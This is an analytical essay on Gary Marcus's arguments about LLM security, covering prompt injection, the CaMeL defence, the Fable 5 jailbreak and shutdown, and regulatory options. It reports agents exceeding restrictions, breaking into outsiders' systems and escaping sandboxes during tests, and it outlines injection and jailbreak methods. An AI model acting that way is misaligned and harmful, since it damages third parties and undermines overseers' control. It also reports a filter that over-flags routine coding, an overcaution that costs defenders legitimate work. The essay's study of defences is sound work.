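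Schneier blames the mixing of instructions and data in a single channel. His examples include the one-dollar car and an email assistant that obeys a message telling it to forward its owner's mail and delete the evidence. He thinks the problem is harder to fix in LLMs than it was in the old telephone network, because the mixing also makes LLMs useful, since we want the text we give a model to change what it does.

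These diagnoses lead to different expectations about better models. If the trouble is a lack of understanding, attacks should fade as models come to understand more. If it is the shared channel, better models may resist familiar attacks, but new attacks will keep working until the design changes. Models have become more capable, and Marcus himself told PBS in August 2026, in an interview published by Brangham and Norris, that the systems were "getting stronger and more powerful". But Rescorla (2026) wrote in July that attackers can still construct input that produces the results they want. The study by Ye and colleagues found roughly what Schneier's diagnosis would lead one to expect. Ordinary injections hidden in a web page succeeded at most 2% of the time against all but one of the models, but injections that imitated the model's own reasoning succeeded 56% to 70% of the time.

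Marcus could answer that capability isn't understanding. His favourite illustration, from June 2025, is that ChatGPT could explain why a queen can't jump over a knight and then make that move in a game. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes his diagnosis hard to test. If every successful attack shows that a model doesn't understand, and no feat of reasoning shows that it does, then no result could count against him. He would need to say in advance what, other than resistance to attack, would show that a model understands.

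Schneier's diagnosis doesn't explain everything either, and it explains little about jailbreaks. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, he concludes simply that there is no foolproof way to stop people using AI models for harmful tasks. Nor does a shared channel always lead to disaster. A human secretary reads both the boss's notes and strangers' letters, but would hardly ever obey a stranger who wrote asking for the contents of the filing cabinet, because the secretary knows who is speaking and whom he works for. That takes a kind of understanding, and Ye and colleagues found that models are bad at one part of it, recognizing who is speaking.

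But sensible offices don't rely on the secretary's understanding alone. Fraudsters sometimes pose as the boss to get staff to pay them, so companies require a second signature on large payments. When a reader observed that human assistants can be tricked too, Schneier replied that we have "millennia of experience" with the mistakes people make and very little with those of AI. Poor understanding probably explains why models fall for attacks that even a trainee would spot. The shared channel better explains why improving the model never guarantees that it will resist attacks, and it also suggests what an engineer could change.

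### Limiting what an agent can do

Hamiel had been recommending a simple set of precautions, which he calls "refrain, restrict, trap", for a couple of years before the Black Hat talks. Organisations should refrain from using LLMs where a mistake would be dangerous, restrict what the system can read and run, and trap its inputs and outputs so that other software can check them for attacks and leaks. None of this requires a better model. Marcus and Hamiel also repeat Nvidia's advice to give agents less autonomy and never to let them install code without a thorough human check. They compare all of these precautions to telling people in a fancy part of Paris to lock their doors when they go away, which is good advice but may not keep out a motivated thief. They think the best defence would be not to use coding agents at all.

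The usual way to restrict an agent is to run it in a sandbox, a sealed environment that cuts it off from the rest of the computer and, if the sandbox is strict, from the internet. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had at first been thrilled by Moltbook, gave Roytburg's readers much the same warning as Marcus had, not to run this on their own machines. He had tried it only in an isolated environment, and "even then I was scared". A sandbox protects only what is outside it. If the owner puts his email inside so that the agent can answer it, an injection can still get at the email. Sandboxes can also fail, and in the summer of 2026 several companies found that theirs had let agents out during tests.

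Removing specific permissions can be more precise. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can see private data, read text from strangers and send information out. Removing any one of these abilities stops an injection from stealing data. For example, an agent that reads private files but can't communicate has no way to leak them. Transformer's *Moltbook isn’t an AI zoo. It’s an unsecured AI biolab* adds that OpenClaw had all three and a persistent memory, so an injection could stay in its stored notes and take effect later. The drawback, clear from what Krebs on Security wrote about OpenClaw, is that the access that makes it dangerous also makes it useful.

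Filters did badly against the attacks by Nasr and colleagues, so trapping is the least dependable of Hamiel's precautions against a determined attacker. Some researchers have therefore tried to design systems that limit the harm a fooled model can do. The best-known attempt is Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

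Suppose a user asks an agent to find the plumber's address in his latest email and send him a payment form. In CaMeL, one model sees only this request and writes a short program to find the email, extract the address and send the form there. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of rules before every action. If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox, the second model may well follow it, but it can't add a step to the program. At worst, it can return the wrong address, and a rule might then require the user's approval before anything is sent to an address that came from an email.

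This protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so rewording the attack doesn't defeat it. In that respect it resembles the parameterised queries that protect databases. Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks such as handling email and making bank transfers. It completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The loss was small on those tasks, but it would be greater where the agent can't plan until it has read the text, as when a user asks it to do whatever a colleague's message requests. Somebody also has to write rules that are strict enough to help without requiring approval so often that users stop reading the requests. CaMeL restricts the agent's actions, but a web page can still make the agent give its user a false summary.

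### Where neurosymbolic AI comes in

Marcus wants a more radical change than adding safeguards around the model. In *LLMs*, a June 2025 post, he says society can hope for the best, shut LLMs down, make companies pay for the harm they cause, or look for "different architectures that can actually obey our instructions". He calls the last option our best hope and complains that few people want to fund it. But he names no such architecture in the post and offers no evidence that one would be harder to attack.

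Marcus comes closest to an argument a few days later, in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, where he says that LLMs lack world models. By a world model he means a lasting record of the things in some part of the world, which the system keeps up to date. A simple example is a chess program's record of where each piece stands. Marcus thinks LLMs make illegal chess moves because they have no such record. Near the end he applies this to security. Claude's instructions forbid it to help with chemical weapons, yet the researcher Adam Gleave reported a jailbreak that got pages of such help. Marcus thinks this happened because Claude can't connect the words of its instructions to a model of human biology, or to a model of the conversation and its participants.

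The jailbreak shows that the instruction failed, but not that a missing world model was the reason, and Marcus doesn't compare Claude with a system that has one. He repeated the claim at an event that December, again without a comparison. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) quotes him as saying "you can't really align" LLMs. The part about the conversation looks promising in hindsight, given what Ye and colleagues found. An explicit record of where each piece of text came from would be a small world model in his sense, and CaMeL's software keeps something very similar.

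A footnote to the same post contains a better argument for his position. Stockfish, the leading chess program, uses a neural network to judge positions, but Marcus believes from reading its code that conventional rules determine which moves it may consider. Even if the network misjudges a position badly, Stockfish will never move a queen through a knight. CaMeL likewise uses a neural network for reading and explicit rules to determine what is allowed. It is neurosymbolic by a broad definition, and it is some evidence that such a design can make agents safer.

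It is mainly evidence about prompt injection, though. The rules of chess are exact, and so is a rule against sending files to unknown addresses, but nobody has an exact rule that separates a historian's question about breaking codes from a thief's. Goertzel makes a similar distinction in *Un-Jailbreakable AI Models Aren’t a Thing*. He says there are working approaches to prompt injection, though they aren't always easy, and he proposes his own architecture. But he concedes in the title that it won't make a model impossible to jailbreak.

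A broad definition also includes systems that Marcus fears. In 2026 he cited Claude Code as a sign that AI companies are quietly adopting symbolic methods, according to Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*. Claude Code is a coding agent, the sort of product that he and Hamiel called a security nightmare. If it counts as neurosymbolic, then adding symbols to a neural network isn't enough to make it secure, and security depends on whether the symbolic part controls what the agent can do. If he means a stricter kind of system that would replace LLMs, he has yet to point to one that security researchers have tried to break. Conventional software also uses explicit rules and data structures, and it has still had security failures such as SQL injection, buffer overflows and the Moltbook database.

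In practice, Marcus asks for external controls on agents. In *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, in October 2026, he called for AI agents to be taken off the market until somebody fixed them, but he didn't say what design would count as a fix. Six weeks earlier, Brangham had asked him on PBS what measures would give a baseline of security. Marcus again said that agents don't comprehend what they are doing, but the technical measures he proposed were close monitoring and the best available sandboxes, which wouldn't give agents that comprehension.

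## What does he want governments to do, and does it follow?

Marcus testified before the US Senate on 16 May 2023, beside Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. His warning about AutoGPT didn't depend on anybody jailbreaking the program. When Senator John Kennedy asked for remedies, Marcus proposed a safety review before any system is widely released, like the US Food and Drug Administration's review of drugs. He also wanted an agency that would monitor products after release and could recall them. The recall he demanded in 2026 would have used that power, which he had been asking Congress to create for three years.

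In his book *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024), Marcus also calls for companies to be liable for damage caused by insecure systems they release. The company collects the revenue from such a system, while much of the damage falls on people who never bought anything from the company. He wants several layers of oversight too, as in aviation, with independent experts checking systems before and after release.

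None of this depends on his strongest claim, that LLMs can never be secure enough to use. Governments have reason to step in whenever the people who could reduce a risk don't suffer the consequences, and that may be true even if guardrails stop 99% of attacks.

In January 2025 Marcus forecast a "perfect storm" in cybersecurity, in the magazine Politico. Marcus (2026), in *Breaking news*, reprints the passage and adds: "Well, here we are." He had given four reasons:

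- Generative AI writes plausible text and fakes video at almost no cost, so criminals can run more scams. (He mentions a $25 million fraud on a Hong Kong bank, though the victim was really the engineering firm Arup.)
- LLMs are open to jailbreaks and prompt injection, for which nobody has a solution.
- Programmers use AI to write code they don't fully understand, and some of it has security holes.
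- The incoming Trump administration meant to deregulate and cut staff, so enforcement would weaken.

Only the jailbreaks and injections concern the security of LLMs themselves. Better guardrails would do little about scams, because a fraudulent email looks much like an honest one. The forecast is hard to score because it gives no dates or amounts of damage. Its political part looks half wrong, because in June 2026 the same administration forced two of the world's most capable models offline. None of the four reasons describes an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer while trying to do its job, which Marcus was mostly writing about by the autumn of 2026.

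### Agents without attackers

On 9 September, Marcus (2026), in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, called for a public boycott, arguing that neither the companies nor the government had a serious plan for the risks. Two weeks later, in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, Marcus (2026) went further and asked for a temporary recall of general-purpose agents. The figure in the title comes from an Axios report about OpenAI and other companies. On 10 October, after The New York Times reported similar trouble at Anthropic, Marcus wrote that agents should come off the market "just like a car with defective brakes". The White House had asked companies for more disclosure, which he compared to asking criminals for monthly reports on their crimes.

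"Tens of thousands" of incidents is less informative than it sounds, because we can't calculate a failure rate without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out, and an incident might be anything from a break-in to a form filled in on the wrong website. Marcus himself reports that most of the incidents were not known to have caused harm in the real world, and reasonably asks about the others.

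Later in the autumn, Marcus named Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and the Australian government among the targets of agents from OpenAI and other companies. The cause of the incidents matters more to his argument than their number. Most seem to have had no outside attacker. The agents went past restrictions while pursuing tasks they had been assigned.

The incidents are therefore good evidence for Marcus's complaint that agents don't weigh the consequences of their actions. They provide hardly any evidence about guardrails against malicious users, because even a perfect defence against jailbreaks would have done little to prevent the incidents.

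A recall might not have prevented them all either. Some agents escaped during companies' own tests, which would continue even if the companies stopped selling agents. In his post of 10 October, Marcus quotes David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI. Robinson mentioned that Anthropic had reported an accidental misconfiguration of its safeguards. He said the companies still operate too much like start-ups and their internal controls are nowhere near what the world expects of a nuclear power station. His criticism is a reason to send inspectors into the laboratories, which Marcus's recall would not do.

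The headline of Marcus's 22 October post describes banks as "taking hits". Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* reports more specifically that banks had detected agents getting into customer accounts, or even attempting transactions, in breach of the banks' policies. Some of these may have been customers' own agents doing what the customers wanted, which would break the banks' rules but would not be theft. Marcus also lists an attack on supermarket refrigerators in France, which he says "may" have involved agents, and a Latin American hacking group that uses them deliberately.

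Marcus is right that rules covering only frontier models, the most capable ones, aren't enough, because the hackers don't need the newest models. Many proposals define the frontier by the computing power used in training, and he points out that even a complete halt to new frontier models would leave the existing ones in circulation. This is also a problem for his own proposed recall, because the government can order a company to switch off a model on its servers but can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

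### The shutdown of Fable 5

The US government had already brought about something close to a recall in June. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They shared an underlying model, but Fable had strong guardrails and was for the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable's guardrails, and the government learned of their report. On Friday afternoon it sent Anthropic an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic employees.

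CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The company complied and objected on the same day. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The demonstration Anthropic had seen revealed a few minor software flaws that were already public and that other companies' models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. But it denied that one narrow jailbreak justified recalling a product with hundreds of millions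 of users, and thought that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new frontier models.

David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's version on Saturday. He claimed that officials had warned Anthropic and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #173* that Amodei tried to explain why he saw no need to shut the model down, and that "this did not go well". Both versions could be true, because an official who thinks a flaw is dangerous will take an explanation of why it is harmless as a refusal.

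The government's worry also went beyond Amazon's report. According to 张, in *白宫向Anthropic摊牌*, a Chinese summary of American press reports, the National Security Agency (NSA) had concluded that users could get past Fable's guardrails and reach the underlying model's sensitive abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. On 18 June officials said Anthropic had to fix the problem and stop arguing that they had exaggerated it. They wanted the company to keep testing all its frontier models for jailbreaks and report what it found, because neither the NSA nor the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had the staff to track every jailbreak.

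Anthropic showed the Amazon paper to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and helped create the Pentagon's first bug bounty programme. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison 2026). According to her account in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Amazon's researchers gave the models code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several more steps by hand to produce scripts that tested the repairs.

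Moussouris considered this the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders. They need to find a vulnerability, patch it and check that the patch works, and anyone who can see the patch can work out where the vulnerability was. She argued that nobody could meaningfully fix the model's behaviour, and that trying would only make it worse at defence. CyberScoop reported that dozens of security experts had signed an open letter against the controls, and Senator Mark Warner asked whether the controls had more to do with the administration's hostility to Anthropic than with national security.

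The government approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It had also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their guardrails, and to report significant jailbreaks promptly.

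### Freedom from jailbreaks as a condition of release

If a government turned a demand to fix one jailbreak into a general rule that no model may be sold while anyone can jailbreak it, the rule would ban every LLM on the market. That assumes Marcus and Anthropic are right that nobody can make a perfectly resistant LLM today. A government may decide to ban LLMs, but it should do so knowingly, not through a technical condition that sounds as if a diligent company could meet it.

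If officials keep such a rule but enforce it only sometimes, they have to choose which companies to punish for something every company does. Warner's suspicion about Anthropic may have been unfair, but such suspicion is likely when everybody breaks the rule. Willison (2026) quotes an Axios report in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking said the solution might come down to an "attitude fix". A company can't design a model to meet that standard.

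The officials accepted a patch for one technique and promises about future testing, rather than insisting on freedom from jailbreaks. Marcus has called this kind of patch superficial since 2023. Moussouris's prediction held up fairly well. Anthropic could block the technique after all, but it admitted that the new filter flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Fable passes flagged requests to an older and weaker model. In *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Luta Security replies that routine coding and debugging is the daily work of defence. Neither side gives a figure for how much legitimate work the filter interrupts.

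It is easier to say that the patch improved security very little. Anthropic tested other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could reproduce the one working attack in the Amazon report. An attacker who lost access to Fable for those 18 days could have used another model for the same attack. This doesn't prove that Fable was harmless, since the NSA may have had better evidence than Amazon's that it has not published. But Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new guardrails and found them extremely strong.

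A yes-or-no test for jailbreaks can't distinguish a trick that gets a routine bug report from one that gives access to all of a model's information about weapons. Anthropic has begun to draft a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would make this distinction. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily somebody could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first three. It would have scored higher on the fourth once newspapers had described it.

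The scale is a clear improvement, but it has a weakness that Anthropic doesn't discuss. It measures what a jailbreak adds to the tools people already have, so a jailbreak's severity score falls each time another company releases a model that will do the same thing without a jailbreak. If every company released a dangerous model, every jailbreak would get a low score. Marcus's objection to regulating only the frontier applies here too, because the models already in use may be doing too much harm, and comparing new models with them won't show it.

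### Recall, liability, review and permissions

Recall is Marcus's boldest proposal and, as he states it, his weakest. A car maker recalls a car because it knows which part is faulty and how to replace it. Marcus wants agents off the market until they are fixed, but he also says that systems built on LLMs will never be secure. If so, his "temporary" recall would never end for agents built on LLMs. He could avoid this by setting a standard short of perfect security for ending the recall, such as a year of independent tests in which agents stop when they meet a restriction.

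The recall would also take agents away from the programmers and security staff who rely on them, while attackers kept whatever they had downloaded or could get from abroad. Moussouris's complaint about losing one company's models would apply with more force to losing all of them. Marcus opens his post about the banks with a remark by Altman that the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the sake of the benefits. Altman's wording is careless, but people already accept this trade-off with cars and medicines. Marcus could fairly reply that the owner of a website that an agent breaks into gets none of the benefit and never agreed to the risk. But that supports compensating the owner at least as much as it supports withdrawing the agent.

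A narrower recall power makes more sense. If one product keeps breaking into other people's systems, a regulator should be able to suspend it until the company finds the cause. The Fable episode shows that this can work for models on a company's servers, since Anthropic switched off both models the same day. It also shows the harm in not having a proper law for the purpose. Officials used export controls, a step that Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls an escalation in how the US restricts AI. As a result, a worry about one jailbreak became a question about users' nationality. An agency of the kind Marcus proposed in 2023 could have asked for the evidence and heard Anthropic's answer first.

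Liability is a good fit for the autumn incidents. Marcus suspects that they were illegal, and links to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. But that law mostly concerns intentional break-ins, and the companies don't seem to have intended these. A rule that a company must pay for damage its agents do to outsiders, whatever it intended, would cover such cases and let the company decide which precautions are worth the money. Marcus adds that the incidents were foreseeable, because he and others had foreseen them. Companies that have now published reports on their own agents' break-ins will find it hard to argue otherwise.

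Liability is harder to apply to jailbreaks, because a user deliberately defeats the guardrails and then commits the crime. Making the developer pay for all the resulting harm would be a little like making a car maker pay for a bank robbery because the robbers escaped in its car. A court could instead ask whether the developer took reasonable care, but it would need an agreed standard, which the severity scale might help to supply. Liability is also least effective where the danger is greatest, because a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, and a developer abroad who gives a model away may be beyond the reach of the courts.

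Prior review could catch some dangers before they harm anyone. Sacks has mocked Amodei's support for it as a wish for a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Kahn (2026) answers that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but a drug regulator reviews a drug for a particular disease and can weigh its benefit to those patients against its side effects. A general-purpose model isn't designed for one particular use, so reviewers have to guess what people will do with it.

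Review had already failed to settle the matter of Fable 5. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped attack its guardrails for a total of thousands of hours before release, yet the government still acted against it three days after the launch. The rules for a legally binding review would have to specify in advance what a model must withstand and which later discoveries would reopen the decision. The review would also need many more staff than CAISI seems to have, and it would come too late for the models that Marcus worried about in his post on the banks, which have already been released.

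The remaining option is to limit what agents may do, whoever made them. According to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026), four of the biggest US banks settled in October on roughly the same rule, that an outside agent may look at a customer's account but can't move money on its own. The rule applies equally to American models, Chinese models and models stripped of their guardrails, whether the agent has gone wrong by itself or been hijacked by a prompt injection. Customers lose some convenience. Banks may also like having a reason to keep out other companies' software, so a regulator would need to check that such limits really are for security.

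Read-only access can also do harm, since an agent that reads an account can leak what it reads. A permission achieves little if the agent can get round it, so software that the agent can't alter has to enforce it. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, warns banks that an agent can create a vulnerability by taking an unexpected step towards its goal, and that staff may struggle to spot this as it happens.

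Big banks have the money and experts to set these limits themselves, but a dentist who installs an agent to answer the surgery's email probably doesn't. Governments could require vendors to sell agents with narrow permissions by default, leaving customers to choose whether to widen them. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI*, suggests public funding for open-source harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools, that get useful work done "without so much power". He also complains that companies keep their trade-offs between capability and security secret. The disclosure Marcus found so feeble may therefore be more useful than he allows. Courts, reviewers and customers would all need to know what agents have been doing before they could decide how far to trust them.
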